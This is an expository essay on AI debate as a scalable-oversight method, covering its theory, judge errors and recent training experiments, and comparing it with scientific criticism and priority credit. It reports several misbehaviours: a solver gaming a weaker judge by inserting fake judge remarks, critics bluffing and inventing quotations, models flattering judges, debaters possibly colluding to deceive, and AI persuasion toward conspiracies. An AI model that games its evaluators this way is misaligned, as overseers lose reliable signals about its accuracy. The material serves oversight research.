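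*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscation with a number that is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he cannot tell which. If he picks one at random to challenge, he has a nine in ten chance of being wrong and losing.

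In this case Bob could teach the judge the fast test. But an expert who senses a mistake somewhere in a long argument usually has no such test to offer. The judge also cannot simply accept "there is a mistake somewhere" as an objection, because Bob could say that about every sound argument too.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against a liar that uses exponentially more. According to the 2025 paper, the debaters have to write out an argument that a person could judge, leaving no part to fill in later. For a large program, this would mean explaining how and why every piece works, thoroughly enough to answer each plausible criticism in advance. The method therefore assumes that such an argument exists and is short enough for a model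 to write.

The prover-estimator protocol keeps the narrowing but changes what Bob does:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, about right or too high.
4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until a person can judge what is left.

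Let p be Bob's probability for the last claim, and let v be 1 if the human judge finds it true and 0 if not. Alice's reward for that round is v − p if she said "too low", p − v if she said "too high", and 0 if she said "about right". In earlier rounds, Bob's estimates for the new subclaims replace the human verdict, so contradicting himself lowers his reward.

Bob can now say that there is a mistake somewhere and give the probability that it is in any particular statement. In the factoring example, he says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to be the one. Each of Alice's ten statements then has a 90 percent chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero, which fits his view that the number is not prime. Suppose a judge could look up the answer, and Alice picks one statement and says that 90 percent is too low. She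 gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said "too high." To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is.

To win, an honest Alice has to be able to answer every subquestion that her argument leads to, and the argument has to be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Even if up to a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless, the majority would still favor the drug, and ρ is 4. An argument with a hundred steps that all have to hold is much more fragile, with a ρ of 100. Bob can give each step a 1 percent chance of being the single false one, which reduces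 the conclusion's probability to zero, and Alice can never show that he is off by more than one percentage point on any step. If Alice can find only arguments that are less stable than the protocol allows, it will reject them even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of caution.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as rounds are added. An honest Alice can count on an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d sets the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096, a small signal to learn from. The bound on the computing Bob needs contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. These are only bounds, so actual training might go better. An early version of the theorem defined stability wrongly, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the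 error. However, if Bob plays well, Alice's average score stays low unless her answers are mostly right, so developers should be able to detect failure by watching that score.

### When the judge is wrong

All these results depend on the person who makes the final check. Many people think that 51 is prime. If the judge is one of them, Alice wins the debate about primes, which she deliberately steered to 51. The range contains 46 numbers that are not prime, and Alice needs the judge to be wrong about only one of them. So a judge who is right about 98 percent of these numbers could still lose every time to a liar who knows which one the judge gets wrong.

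The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, treats such systematic error as a central problem for debate. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* attributes it to people's prior beliefs, limited attention, biases and moral blind spots. Letting judges check answers may not help. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people grew more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a debater who exploited a bias won 63 percent of most judges' decisions, but two of the eight decisions that rested on inconsistencies in the debaters' stories.

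UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* offers a partial remedy. Suppose people are wrong about at most 2 percent of some set of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may then mark up to 2 percent of the questions and overrule the judge on them. Alice wins only if her argument still holds whichever questions he marks. In the debate about primes, Bob could mark one number. He would mark 51, and the lie would fail. But if Alice had honestly said 18, he could have beaten her by overruling the judge about 53. She would have to make a weaker claim that would hold despite one error, such as "between 17 and 19".

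The proposal leaves open which questions the 2 percent refers to. People may be wrong about 2 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer almost every debate toward those questions. A reader raised another difficulty, which applies to any narrow topic. Questions about aspirin and first heart attacks make up far less than 2 percent of medical questions, so Bob could overrule the judge on all of them, and Alice could not defend any advice to the 65-year-old man. Choosing the percentage is also hard. Developers could estimate it by paying teams of experts to answer a sample of questions more carefully. They could also raise it until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little, but that would not show that the result was safe.

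*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2026 analysis in which Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win and argue that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. The jury's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the worst question a liar can lead it to. Suppose one juror wrongly thinks that 49 is prime, another 51 and a third 57. A liar could fool each of them alone, but the majority is right about every number.

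A jury gains little when its members make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury of small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Carro and colleagues found that voting improved the decisions of groups of people but brought no significant gain for panels of AI judges. How a jury combines scores also matters. *RoPoLL* proves that one corrupted judge can distort an ordinary average without limit, while a more robust average tolerates corruption in up to half the jury.

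### Debate compared with scientific criticism

| | Scientific criticism | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who criticizes | Reviewers, then anyone who takes an interest | An opponent of similar ability, in every debate |
| What critics gain | Credit for a good objection, but little penalty for missing an error | The reward for winning |
| Duty to answer | Strong before publication, weaker afterward | A debater with no reply usually loses |
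| Evidence | Anything critics can go and find out, including by new experiments | What the debaters can show the judge |
| Time | Years or decades | A fixed number of statements |
| Who decides | The whole field, gradually | One judge or a small jury |

Debate is stronger than peer review in the two areas where peer review is weakest, incentives and coverage. The reviewers who missed two-thirds of the planted errors faced no penalty for missing them, while a debater that misses a fatal flaw loses the game. Much published work also gets no serious criticism after it appears, whereas every answer in debate training can face an opponent.

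Science has an advantage over AI debate when the evidence does not yet exist, because scientists can produce it. Redfield and other critics could have argued with the original team for years about whether the DNA was clean enough. Instead, she washed the DNA and checked what remained. Two models debating the 2010 paper could have identified purification as the weak step, but the judge would still have had to guess what a cleaner sample would contain. Developers can partly address this by letting debaters run programs or quote documents, though Irving and colleagues insist that any material revealed this way must be impossible to fake. But debaters cannot settle a question about a bacterium by running a program unless someone has already made the measurements.

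Scientific critics can lose at first and win later. Redfield never persuaded the researchers she criticized, but she did not need to, because other biologists could read both sides and decide for themselves. In debate training, the judge's verdict changes the policy at once. If the judge is wrong, the losing debater cannot appeal, and the policy becomes more likely to give the false answer next time. Developers could keep the transcripts and have other judges reconsider a sample of the verdicts.

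Scientists can leave a question open as long as they need to. Irving and colleagues want something similar in debate, with judges rewarding a debater that admits ignorance and shows that the admission is justified. For example, Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and Bob could then win by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. It is hard to strike the right balance between rewarding admissions of ignorance and rewarding answers. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance on every question, but they might miss a confident answer to a question neither debater could settle if the opponent failed to persuade the judge that it was still open.

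## What happens when models are trained by debate

The theorems about debate assume optimal play, so only experiments can show whether training by debate makes a real model's answers more accurate. Few researchers had run such experiments before 2026.

Earlier experiments mostly tested whether reading a debate helps a judge. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer without an opponent. Judges did better with debate. Akbir Khan and colleagues got a similar result in 2024 with language models as debaters, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak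 Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves, so some of it probably came from debaters showing them evidence they lacked. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an experiment in which training the debaters raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants brought no such gain. The researchers assigned the debaters' sides, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers.

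### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for high school students. The researchers used the answers to measure accuracy but kept them out of debate training, to imitate tasks that have no answer key.

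1. Alice, the solver, reasons privately about a problem and then writes a solution.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Her reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob gets the rest. If she wins six votes, she earns 0.75 and he earns 0.25.
4. Training adjusts the policy, which plays both roles, to earn more in each.

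The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge could solve about 67 percent of the test problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was grading a stronger one. For comparison, the researchers also trained the policy without Bob, and with verifiable rewards from the answer key.

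| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with the answer key raised the peak by 4.7 points, and adding a critic raised it by 2.1. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that debate recovered 45 percent of the gap (2.1 / 4.7 is about 0.45). That percentage sounds more impressive than a gain of two points, and it depends on a single run with the answer key. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would have been 37 percent. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they admit that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

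More importantly, accuracy without a critic rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy leveled off near its peak. A developer without an answer key sees only the reward, so she can't tell when to stop training. If she trains the policy against the judge alone, she will probably train too long and end up with a worse model than she had halfway through.

The difference came from the judge's verdicts. Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 75 are right. Early in training, the judge approves 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Later, Alice has learned to sound convincing, and the judge approves 74 of the right ones and 22 of the wrong ones. Her reward has risen from 80 to 96 percent of the maximum, while the judge's accuracy has fallen from 85 to 77 percent. That is only 2 points better than a judge that approved everything, which would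 teach Alice nothing.

Kenton and colleagues therefore measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

This measure is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the invented example, it falls from 0.58 to 0.24. In the experiment, it declined steadily without a critic but kept its level for much longer with one.

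### What the two players learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A trick like this works on any problem, but a mathematical technique works on only some. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the policy trained on the answer key lost much of its performance on new problems, while the policy trained on the judge's approval lost less of its ability to win approval. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to fool a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could do a lot of damage.

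With a critic, Alice stopped the impersonation, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

The training reward overrode the instructions given to both Alice and Bob. Bob's usual instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he earned reward only from votes against Alice. The researchers also tried instructing Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, and sometimes revealed this ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"), but with training her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak.

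Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, are not very concerned about Bob's dishonesty. Because users will see only Alice's first answer, the two want Bob to attack it as hard as he can, like an attorney who argues a case regardless of its merits. This is reasonable if the aim is accuracy but harder to accept if the aim is honesty, because the same model plays both parts. Rewarding Bob's bluffs strengthens a tendency to bluff in the model that will later answer users, though the experiment did not test whether that tendency appears outside the debate. Training two separate models would avoid the problem but take twice the memory.

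### Why Bob needed a word limit

In early runs with no limit on length, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer. The judge was biased toward long arguments, so Bob won on almost every problem and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Alice loses whether she is right or wrong, her reward no longer favors correct answers over wrong ones.

The researchers then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted reward for going over. All three caps kept the game balanced, though at 150 words Bob started using bold type and occasionally dominated. A drawback of the caps is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

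They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. Alice alone fooled this judge very quickly. Bob's critiques helped, but he often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge tended to believe him. Letting Alice reply to the critique made up for much of this. With a rebuttal, her accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched her accuracy under the ordinary judge without one. The rebuttals were crude, with capital letters and accusations against Bob, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics. Rebuttals did not help with the ordinary judge.

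Other remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking than before.

### Critics that fooled the judge

Wells and colleagues studied a similar game at about the same time and found more problems. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the game, the critic would first call a solution correct, then call it wrong in the final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

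The solver was able to improve under such a judge because training compares several attempts at the same problem. As long as the judge rejects right answers a little less often than wrong ones, right answers still score higher on average. The solver could therefore keep learning for a while as the judge got worse, but not once the judge's verdicts no longer depended on whether the answers were right.

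Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues used easier mathematics problems, which their starting model could already mostly solve and judge. They limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, to leave room for improvement. In the DeepMind experiment, both players still had skills to learn. This explanation is plausible because a critic with no room to improve at finding errors can still learn to bluff better.

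Difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. The DeepMind critic also fooled its judge until the researchers capped its critiques, and in the longer game of Wells and colleagues the critic spoke last. Nobody has yet varied the difficulty, the cap and the speaking order one at a time. For now, the two studies suggest that debate can improve a solver's answers, but that how accurate the judge remains depends on details of the game that developers don't yet know how to set in advance.

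### Does the critic need training?

If an ordinary critic works as well as a trained one, developers could avoid teaching a model to bluff. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this using a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, the group had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then picked the responses that did best with the judge, because training would make responses like these more common.

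Picking solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs. Adding a critic largely fixed this. But picking the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one did not measurably change the accuracy of the chosen solutions. The sample had only 28 questions, and the method was too noisy to detect a small benefit.

The DeepMind team concluded the opposite, that Bob has to learn alongside Alice, because fixed critics did no better than no critic in their preliminary runs. The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia's method treats each question separately, so the solver can't learn a trick on one question and carry it over to the next, as Alice did with her impersonations. A fixed critic may be enough until the solver learns something the critic can't counter. Arcadia plans to compare its method with full training runs, which should help settle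 the question.

### People and models as judges

Other recent experiments measured how well judges decide when the debaters are untrained. These experiments are less direct evidence about training, but training rewards debaters based on the judge's verdict, so the reward can't be better than the verdict.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each person chose an answer, read a debate and chose again. About half held a general belief that pointed to the wrong answer, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

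Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Under consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The debate figures fit 38 and 53 right answers out of 92, so the group was small. It happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. A judge who picks the right one of two options 57.6 percent of the time also provides a weak reward. Combining people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy more, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

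Models benefited less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent (which could be chance), and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic, and Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it. That result is hard to interpret, because the model had instructions both to stay in character and to change its mind if it met strong reasons.

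Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The model judges probably already had most of the facts that the human judges lacked. If so, debate would help less in training, where the judge is nearly always a model because models are faster and cheaper than people.

Human judges also have cognitive biases that a debater could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment in which models debated who committed the crime in a detective story. Researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, using needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim that would color what followed. The 369 participants shifted toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The estimates for the four techniques ranged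 from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any single technique.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical attempts at manipulation might work less well. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge. Spotting the manipulation seemed to help participants resist it. The 30 percent who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else.

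Participants were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63 percent) than when it spoke second (41 percent). But there were only four stories, and the same side always went first in each, so the difference may be due to two of the mysteries being easier rather than to speaking order.

The most encouraging results for model judges come from Elasky and colleagues. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles with colored grids, and let the critic agree with the proposed solution. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. One of the gains shrank to 7 points when the researchers simplified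 the judge's instructions.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right answers about as often as before. This is good for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. A single independent critique may therefore be enough for a developer who only wants to label answers.

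### Does the truth have an advantage?

The case for debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A related but stronger hope is that true claims are more persuasive than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested that hope with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued for or against it. They reported their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A fact-checking model rated 91 percent of the theories false.

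| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger. But more people in that experiment changed their minds by a large amount, at least 40 points, when the model argued against the theory (16 percent) than when it argued for it (7 percent).

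The truth gains an advantage when the speaker can't invent evidence. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and had little effect on how well it debunked them. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it had been told to support, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

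Even then, GPT-4o could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A judge who checked its claims one at a time would have found little wrong. An opponent could supply the missing context, which is one reason to prefer debate to fact-checking alone.

These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. At the end, a second conversation corrected the false claims, which was the closest they came to a refutation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. But the participants also learned that the first model had misled them. In a debate, each side accuses the other of misleading the judge, and nobody tells the judge which accusation is true.

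Sincerity may also give a debater an advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They took a model's belief to be the answer it gave most often in five attempts, and dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer. The models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared their arguments directly, it rated the insincere ones higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

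The first result fits the theory of debate, but the judge may have been agreeing with the debaters' positions rather than responding to their sincerity, because it was also a language model and probably shared many of their moral views. In the same study, when the researchers described a judge with opposing views and let the models choose a side, the models tended to choose the judge's side over their own, so they were flattering the judge before the debate began.

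In perhaps the most telling test, the DeepMind team used the answer key to train Bob to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, whatever it was. He made slow progress, but when they trained him to give the verdict himself, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. Kenton and colleagues suspect that he struggled to persuade the judge because it was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy.

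### When debate has helped

The clearest condition for debate training to help is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit in two of the five pairings, and in both the critic was no better than the judge. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five.

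The judge must also check what the critic says. In the three successful pairings, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. In the other two, they did so less often once a critic had spoken. When the judge was the open model gpt-oss-20B, between 67 and 82 percent of correct verdicts involved such checking under consultancy, but only between 16 and 31 percent did under debate, where it instead summarized what each side had said. A follow-up post, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports gains in mathematics too, but again only for judges above a certain level of ability. The original study had only five pairings, so it is hard to separate these two conditions from general capability.

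Both players must also be trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that two debaters who already wanted to deceive the judge could cooperate to do it. So they recommend starting debate training while the model is still well behaved enough not to collude, and warn against relying on debate to control a model that may already be untrustworthy.

All the successful training so far has been on problems with definite answers, mostly in mathematics. If a critic says that Alice dropped a minus sign in line four, the judge can check. But suppose Alice advises the 65-year-old man against aspirin, and Bob objects that she gave too little weight to the man's fear of a heart attack. The judge can't check that objection in the same way, so style and flattery are more likely to affect the decision. Kenton and colleagues expect such questions to be harder for judges but have not yet tested any.

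On present evidence, a developer who already uses an AI judge for checkable work should add a critic and keep its statements short. Before doing so, she should use questions with known answers to confirm that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge does its own checking. She should repeat the test during training, because the critic may learn new tricks that fool the judge. For questions without definite answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest keeping a more powerful judge out of training and using its verdicts in place of known answers. That could reveal when the policy has learned to fool the weaker judge, but it would miss any mistake that both judges make.

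## Priority credit and what a reward pays for

A critic in debate training earns reward by winning votes, while scientists earn credit mainly by being first. Robert Merton described this custom, the priority rule, in 1957. The first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, even if others make it only slightly later. In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen (2017) repeats a remark by the French scientist François Arago, which Merton had quoted, that priority "may depend on weeks, on days, on hours, on minutes."

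Economists and philosophers have argued that the priority rule is useful, though it can look like simple vanity. In the economic argument, which Romero summarizes, scientists can't sell a published finding because anyone can use it, so credit rewards them instead.

It is less clear that credit makes scientists share work in progress. Heesen reports Michael Strevens's argument that a scientist should keep her data and half-formed ideas secret while she works, because they would help her rivals, and publish the discovery as soon as it is finished. In 1610 Galileo announced his first sight of Saturn's rings as an anagram, which established his claim without revealing what he had seen.

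Heesen replies that most big discoveries consist of smaller steps, each worth publishing. Suppose two equally able scientists race through two steps, each worth 16 units of credit. The second step takes a third as long as the first on average. If both scientists publish the first step as soon as they finish it, each can expect 16 units. A scientist who hides the first step gets a head start on the second and can expect 17 if her rival still publishes, so both will hide. But if the harder first step earned 24 units and the second earned 8, hiding would bring her only 14.5. Heesen proves that when credit is proportional to difficulty, scientists who want as much credit as possible will share every step.

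### A race with three scientists

The best-known argument for the priority rule is that it spreads researchers over rival approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. X-rays are more promising, so every chemist who wants the best method chooses them. If only model-building can find the structure, they never find it.

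Suppose three scientists want the same result. Approach A has a 0.50 chance of success with two people working on it and a 0.54 chance with three. Approach B has a 0.26 chance with one. If both succeed, each approach is equally likely to be first, and the winning team splits the credit. Two scientists are already working on A, and the third has to choose between joining them and trying B alone.

| Third scientist joins | Her expected credit | Chance that someone succeeds |
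|---|---|---|
| Approach A | 0.54 / 3 = 0.18 | 54% |
| Approach B | 0.26 × 0.75 = 0.195 | 63% |

If she joins B, she gets all the credit when only B succeeds (0.13), and she wins half the races in which both teams succeed (0.065). A scientist who only wanted to be on the team most likely to succeed would join A, but the ambitious one joins B, which raises the chance that someone succeeds by nine percentage points.

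But ambition doesn't always lead her to the choice that is best for the community. If B's chance of success is b, the community gains from her move whenever b is above 0.08, but she gains credit only when b is above 0.24. Between those values she stays on A, where she adds four percentage points to the team's chance of success and gets a third of the credit, most of which would otherwise go to her teammates.

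Kitcher also found that a large community can stay stuck on one method when an alternative needs several people before it makes any progress, because a scientist who switches alone gains nothing. Kitcher suggested that heads of laboratories can help, because they can move a whole group at once.

*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains that the runner-up should get nothing because, in science, a second success usually adds little to the first. If every success earned full credit, B would be worth 0.26 to the third scientist, including 0.065 for solving a problem that A had already solved. The priority rule removes that 0.065, so it sends more people to the stronger approach than a rule that rewarded every success.

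### Paying before anyone has checked

Romero objects that this argument assumes the winner has really discovered something. Journals give credit at publication, when reviewers have judged the method but nobody has repeated the experiment. The credit also tends to last. Among the landmark cancer papers that Amgen tried to replicate, those whose results did not replicate had about as many citations as those whose results did.

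The rule also discourages people from checking results later, because a successful replication isn't new and a failed one is hard to publish. When three laboratories failed to replicate one of Bem's results on extrasensory perception, the journal that had published his paper rejected theirs because it did not accept direct replications. Romero thinks the assumption is more reasonable for the historical discoveries in mathematics and physics that Merton had in mind.

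Racing can make the work worse even when the finding is real. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures scored on objective measures of quality. They used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Researchers were 60 percent more likely to race for the structures at the 90th percentile and finished them more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

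The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the archive and who cared less about publishing first. This suggests that the pattern can't be fully explained by promising proteins being harder to work on. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, and Hill and Stein estimate that doing so has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### How bad methods spread without cheating

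Romero's scientists respond to incentives. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show that methods can get worse even if nobody responds to incentives at all. They simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory detects a true hypothesis with probability W and puts in effort e, between 1 and 100. Its chance of mistaking a false hypothesis for a true one is

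W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Effort reduces these mistakes but takes time, so careful laboratories start fewer studies. Journals publish new findings only if they are positive. With W fixed at 0.8, the formulas give these averages for new research over 100 time steps:

| | Careful laboratory (e = 75) | Careless laboratory (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62 | 100 |
| False hypotheses mistaken for true | 5% | 67% |
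| Findings published | 8 | 68 |
| Published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

In the simulation, an old laboratory occasionally closes, and a successful one founds a new laboratory that copies its methods with small random changes. All the scientists are honest, and none decides to cut corners. But laboratories that happen to put in less effort publish more, so they found more new laboratories. Over time, effort falls to its minimum.

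Smaldino and McElreath then set a laboratory's penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the reward for the original finding. Even when half of all studies were replications, this only slowed the decline, because the most successful laboratories were those that had cut corners and escaped detection. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original, but the main conclusion still held.

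The decline depends on the assumption that care never helps a laboratory publish. In Stewart and Plotkin's model in *The natural selection of good science* (2020), effort also improves the choice of hypotheses, so a laboratory could raise the share of true ones from 1 percent toward 25 percent. A laboratory that reduced its effort then tested worse hypotheses and published less, so high effort could persist. Low effort could persist too, and the outcome depended on how much effort the laboratories started with. Giving every laboratory good hypotheses regardless of effort did not help, because care then brought no extra publications.

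This kind of model is closer to AI training than Kitcher's is. Kitcher's scientist compares 0.18 with 0.195 and moves. A policy doesn't need to compare anything, because training makes high-scoring habits more common in much the way that successful laboratories pass on their methods. Developers therefore can't rely on deterrence in the usual sense. A threat can change the behavior of a person who has never been punished, but a penalty in training has no effect until some answer receives it. (A model that reasons about its own training may be an exception.)

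Developers have a big advantage over universities because they can change the scoring rule overnight. Stewart and Plotkin's result suggests that under the new rule, care should raise the reward from the start, as it does when careless answers fail the check.

### Rewarding variety

Training tends to narrow a policy to one way of solving each kind of problem. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, tried to prevent this with a rule very close to Kitcher's divided prize. The policy makes eight attempts at a problem, and a check marks each one right or wrong. A larger model then groups the attempts by their general strategy. The size of the adjustment that training makes for an attempt depends on

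(1 / f^α) × (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and f is the number of attempts that share its strategy. The developers choose α between 0 and 1, and 0 gives the ordinary algorithm.

Suppose the problem is x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Six attempts use the quadratic formula correctly, one factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, and one gets it wrong. The ordinary algorithm gives each correct attempt a weight of 0.38. With α = 1, the factoring attempt keeps its 0.38, while the six that used the formula get about 0.06 each, for a total of 0.38. Unlike the priority rule, this weighting rewards every strategy that works, regardless of which came first.

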